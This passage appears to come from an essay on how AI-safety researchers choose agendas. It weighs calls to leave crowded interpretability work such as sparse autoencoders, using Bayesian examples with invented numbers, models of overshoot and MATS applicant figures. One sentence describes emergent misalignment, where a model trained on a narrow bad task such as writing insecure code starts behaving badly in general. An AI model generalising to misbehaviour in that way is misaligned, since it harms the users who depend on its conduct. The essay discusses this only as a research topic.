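McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did do some design work. In *Gemma Scope 2*, they describe a new way to start training the multi-layer tools from single-layer ones without filling them with near-duplicate features. They say they made the release in response to a surge of work using SAEs to study models. So the team that thought the field had invested too much in SAEs was responding to continued demand for them and making them easier to use.

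Newcomers probably get a mixed message from the release. The team said the ARENA course would switch its materials to the new tools, so a student could easily meet SAEs in a practical exercise before reading any warning about them. An employer's interest is easier to see in the official announcement than in the team's advice. The announcement was more enthusiastic than the team's own posts, and in it the company said the tools would support "even more ambitious research" and could help trace risks across a model's entire "brain".

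### How much should a call change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how a caller's interests affect the strength of their evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an agenda is crowded and then hears a senior researcher warn people away from it. As with the crowd on easy problems,

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | crowded) / P(warning | not crowded)

where both probabilities depend on who is speaking. All the numbers in this table are invented:

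| Who gives the warning | Chance if crowded | Chance if not crowded | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival with a different agenda | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Someone warning against their own work | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Someone who has already begun to move to new work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |

The rival's warning is weak evidence that the agenda is crowded, because the rival would probably have given it anyway. The researcher who warns against their own work is less likely to speak up even when the agenda is crowded, but would almost never do so if it weren't, so their warning is stronger evidence. The DeepMind team probably belongs between the last two rows. It had a lot invested in SAEs, but it was already exploring other directions when it gave its warning.

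The commenter who had long criticised mechanistic interpretability is a real example closer to the first row. They had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems years earlier, so readers could learn little from another criticism in 2025 about how the field had changed. But if the early criticism turns out to be right, readers have some reason to trust the commenter's judgement on the next question.

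Readers can also overreact to a warning from an insider. Suppose 20 people have built their careers on an agenda, and each independently has a 5% chance of warning against it even if it isn't crowded. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the agenda is crowded and each insider has a 40% chance of speaking up, at least one almost certainly will. A reader who knows only that some insider has given a warning should therefore raise their estimate from 50% to about 61%, far below the 89% in the table. The right estimate depends on how many other insiders had the chance to speak and what they said.

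Repeating a call adds little evidence. Nanda's talk about pragmatic interpretability made the same case as his team's essay, so a reader who has already taken the essay into account should barely update after the talk. Two independent insiders, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the reader's confidence to 98%.

These calculations assume that the reader knows only who gave a warning and what they recommended. But an argument can be right whatever its author stands to gain. The linear probe's win in the DeepMind experiment would be just as real if Nanda had wanted everyone to leave SAEs for selfish reasons. His interests would be a reason to check whether the comparison was fair, as Sam Marks did, and to look for tests by people with other interests.

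A caller's interests matter most for claims that readers can't check. The DeepMind team offered only its impression that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven work, and Wentworth relied on his own experience when he said that physicists tend to see a way into the core problems. Newcomers have to take much more of Wentworth's case on trust than of the DeepMind team's case against SAEs, so they should worry more about his taste for physics than about who employs the DeepMind team.

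## What happens if everyone heeds the same call?

A call to leave a crowded agenda can become bad advice if too many readers follow it. In the earlier example, 80 people work on one agenda, 20 work on another that matters equally, and n people on an agenda produce 10√n units of output. The first person to move raises the total by about half a unit. Each further move helps less, and after 30 moves, when each agenda has 50 people, the total starts to fall.

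| People who move | Split | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 134 |
| 15 | 65 / 35 | 140 |
| 30 | 50 / 50 | 141 |
| 45 | 35 / 65 | 140 |
| 60 | 20 / 80 | 134 |
| 80 | 0 / 100 | 100 |

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team addressed its call to the "marginal" interpretability researcher, meaning one additional person deciding what to work on while everyone else's work stays the same. But everyone in the crowded agenda can read the essay, and none of them can tell from it whether they are among the 30 who should leave. If all 80 leave, they end up far worse off than if nobody had.

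A call does little harm if it leads somewhat too many researchers to leave. It would do net harm only if more than 60 of the 80 left, and there is little evidence that calls persuade anyone to leave at all. A caller who expects to persuade one reader in ten need not worry about causing too many departures. The risk is greater when people find out late what others have done, or copy each other.

### Late news and imitation

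Suppose the latest headcount is always a year old, and 15 people move from the first agenda to the second every six months as long as that headcount shows the first is larger.

| Month | Actual split | Split in the headcount | People who then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 65 / 35 | 80 / 20 | 15 |
| 12 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 | 15 |
| 18 | 35 / 65 | 65 / 35 | 15 |
| 24 | 20 / 80 | 50 / 50 | 0 |

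People should have stopped moving at month 12. By the time they see this in the headcount, 60 have moved and the total is back at 134. The overshoot is the number who move during the delay, so a headcount only six months old would halve it.

Anyone who judges an agenda by its conference papers is likely looking at choices that people made over a year ago. In *neel nanda mats applications open due aug 29*, Nanda set a 29 August application deadline for a round of his MATS stream whose research phase ended on 27 March. A participant who then submitted a paper to NeurIPS in May would present it in December, more than 15 months after applying.

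People also copy each other, especially when they can't judge an agenda for themselves. A crowd's judgement is most reliable when its members judge independently. But scientists talk to each other all the time, and according to *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (2010), the resulting herding makes trends last longer than the facts justify, mainly in subjects where the facts are not obvious. Alignment is one of those subjects, since it is not at all obvious whether an agenda will make future AI systems safer.

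People who copy a senior researcher's ideas can also miss part of the message. In April 2026, a newcomer who drew heavily on Nanda's writing published a map of interpretability, *The Field at a Glance*, and described the field as arguably one of the most neglected parts of AI safety. Nanda had said the previous summer that interpretability was probably too popular.

Researchers can cluster even without a leader to copy. *Mathematical models for chemotaxis and their applications in self-organisation phenomena* (2018) uses equations for cells that move towards a chemical to model academics who drift towards the problems they notice. The drift is enough to produce "hot" topics. In this model, unlike in the square-root example, solving one problem can create others. An agenda where this happens often can take in more people before it becomes crowded.

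A problem worth pursuing alone may be a bad bet when several top teams are racing to solve it, as *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out. The DeepMind team similarly warns in a footnote that once a finding goes viral, many people will have the same idea for a follow-up. Its example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* calls the topic a new agenda and already lists 17 papers on it.

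Several callers can also overshoot together. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper arguing that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them, cites four calls in roughly the same direction, including the DeepMind essay. In the example, if four callers each persuade a different 15 people, 60 people move, although each caller asked for only half the number needed. Calls in the other direction help offset this. For instance, an ICML position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and Semenova (2026) calls for clearer foundations instead of more ad hoc methods.

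### Saying how many, and who

Someone who calls for researchers to leave an agenda could say how many should keep working on it. The DeepMind team did not do this in either of its calls, so readers can't tell when enough people have left.

The target could be rough, because the total hardly changes near its peak. A caller who aimed for a 60/40 split instead of 50/50 would lose less than one unit out of 141. Somebody would still have to keep count and announce when the field had reached the target. The DeepMind team wrote that it looked forward to no longer considering its approach neglected, but didn't say how it would recognise when that time had come.

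With a target, readers can coordinate without talking to each other. In the example, 30 of the 80, or 3/8, should leave. Each of the 80 could toss three coins and leave if exactly one lands heads, which has a probability of 3/8. Between 22 and 38 people would then usually leave, and the total rounds to 141 throughout that range.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo advises readers to assume that they are choosing for many more people than themselves. Others may copy them or reason as they do, and Ngo thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. He compares many arguments about marginal impact to an investor's plan to ride a bubble and sell just before it bursts. Both depend on guessing what other people will do while those people are making the same guess.

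Taken literally, the rule works badly in the example. Picking a single agenda for all 100 people yields 100 units, whichever agenda it is, while picking a probability for everyone to use yields about 141. Ngo mostly applies the rule differently, to favour research that rewards deep investigation over research that would be useless or harmful if too many people did it. This is good advice when agendas differ in how many people they can absorb, though a newcomer may find that as hard to judge as crowding.

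Training programmes can avoid much of the problem because they decide how many places to offer. When MATS reduced the proportion of interpretability research in early 2025, participants did not have to guess how many others would switch. Programmes could still overshoot if several made the same change without telling each other, but they can compare plans more easily than newcomers can because there are far fewer of them.

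### Changing the question and staying in the agenda

Smith and colleagues wanted people who stayed with SAEs to study and repair the technique's faults. If every SAE researcher followed this advice, they would all stay on the agenda and spread out over its known faults. If too many of them picked the same fault, switching to another would take little work, because they would keep their code and most of what they had learned.

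Lydia Nottingham's advice to look for the most neglected problem inside a popular area works in a similar way. Suppose the agenda with 80 people consists of five equally important problems. Four of them have 19 people each and the fifth has four. If each problem follows its own square-root rule, scaled so that an even spread of the 80 people would produce the same 89 units as before, then

gain from one more person on the fifth problem ≈ 2.24/√4 ≈ 1.12

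This is exactly what the same person would add in the smaller agenda. A newcomer could therefore follow a call to leave the crowd while still working on the larger agenda.

The arithmetic suggests a stopping point for Nottingham's argument, although a reader objected that the argument has none. It makes sense to keep narrowing the search while other people are likely to produce the same result anyway. After that, a narrower problem is no less crowded and is probably less important. The example assumes that the fifth problem matters as much as the other four, but a real one may have only four people working on it because hardly anyone needs the answer.

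### When staying is better

So far, everyone in the example has been equally good at everything. Now take a newcomer who is three times as productive in the crowded agenda as in the other one, perhaps because of a doctorate in the relevant mathematics. Counting this person as three people in the crowded agenda and as one elsewhere,

staying adds 3 × 0.56 ≈ 1.7 units, and leaving adds about 1.1

The newcomer should stay, even though the agenda is crowded and the call is correct for most people. With the 80/20 split, anyone who is more than twice as productive in the crowded agenda should stay, since √(80/20) = 2. Once 30 people have left, anyone even slightly more productive there should stay. If 60 leave, even people who are somewhat less productive there should go back.

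A target size therefore isn't enough, because the wrong people may leave even if the right number do. Coin flips are no better, since on average they send away three in eight of those with rare skills. Ngo admits that his own rule is blunt for people in unusual situations. The DeepMind team handles this problem best. It tells readers to choose according to their comparative advantage, adds that they know their own situation far better than the team does, and lists skills that interpretability researchers can use elsewhere, such as investigating one strange behaviour in depth. It says less about who should continue reverse-engineering.

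The skills that matter most do seem to vary by agenda. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares applicants for summer 2026 with those whom mentors ranked. Interpretability mentors put the most weight on mathematics, while mentors in AI control and oversight put the most on software engineering and soft skills.

But newcomers may not know where they would be three times as productive. MATS (2026) found that application materials explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but almost nothing about how they did afterwards. If a programme with these records can't predict much, newcomers should be cautious about their own guesses. Someone who expects to be only 20% better in the crowded agenda should still leave it at 80/20.

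Trying the work is more informative. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher describes spending six months on mechanistic interpretability without getting very far. The researcher considered poor research taste and a lack of mentors as explanations, but decided the main problem was a lack of motivation for work on basic methods. They left when the public was more enthusiastic about interpretability than ever. Someone who loved that work might have had just as good a reason to ignore a call to leave.

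### Are the destinations filling up?

At the end of 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) listed an estimated 30 to 60 FTEs for the agenda and only three outputs, including the DeepMind essay. Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate in 2026, and it is early to expect much published work from newcomers who heeded the essay. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) set a deadline of 23 December 2025, about three weeks after the essay appeared, and accepted applicants began five weeks of exploration in February.

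Interest in pragmatic interpretability seems to be growing. Nanda's summer stream at MATS was open to whatever method suits a problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning, and by then he had worked with about 60 participants. In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic of the DeepMind essay reports seeing its view "more of lately". In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put pragmatic interpretability first in a list of six orientations within the field. This suggests that the approach is well known, though it could still be short of people.

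The number of applicants to MATS is a better measure of competition for places. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams (about 76 per stream), 699 to at least one of 11 streams on dangerous-capability evaluations (about 64 per stream), and 627 to at least one of 13 on control and oversight (about 48 per stream). Someone who chose evaluations over interpretability to avoid competition would have faced nearly as much of it.

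These figures can't show whether pragmatic interpretability is crowded, because the analysis combines all interpretability streams and leaves out Nanda's. Many people must also have applied to all three groups, since only about 600 from the main experimental track reached this stage. And having many applicants per mentor may mean that an agenda has too few mentors, in which case another experienced researcher would add a lot to it.

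The clearest rush is into training language models to describe a model's activations in words. This topic includes Activation Oracles, Nottingham's example of what an unusual choice inside a popular area might lead to. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) calls the topic "a burgeoning direction". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites at least nine works on it, including one on building better Activation Oracles and another on how hard the current ones are to use for safety. A newcomer who picked this topic in late 2026 because it was unusual would be too late. The topic may still not be crowded, because researchers could be finding new questions as fast as new people arrive.

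Agent foundations shows no sign of crowding. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the share on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The 2020 percentages probably rest on very few papers, since they match 6 and 19 papers out of 34. The figures also end before Ngo's essay, so they don't reflect any response to it.

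A small agenda can still attract more newcomers than its few researchers can teach. Dovetail planned to take about four to six fellows in one round. If 30 physicists answered Wentworth's call in the same year, most of them would have to learn the subject on their own, even if the field needed more researchers.
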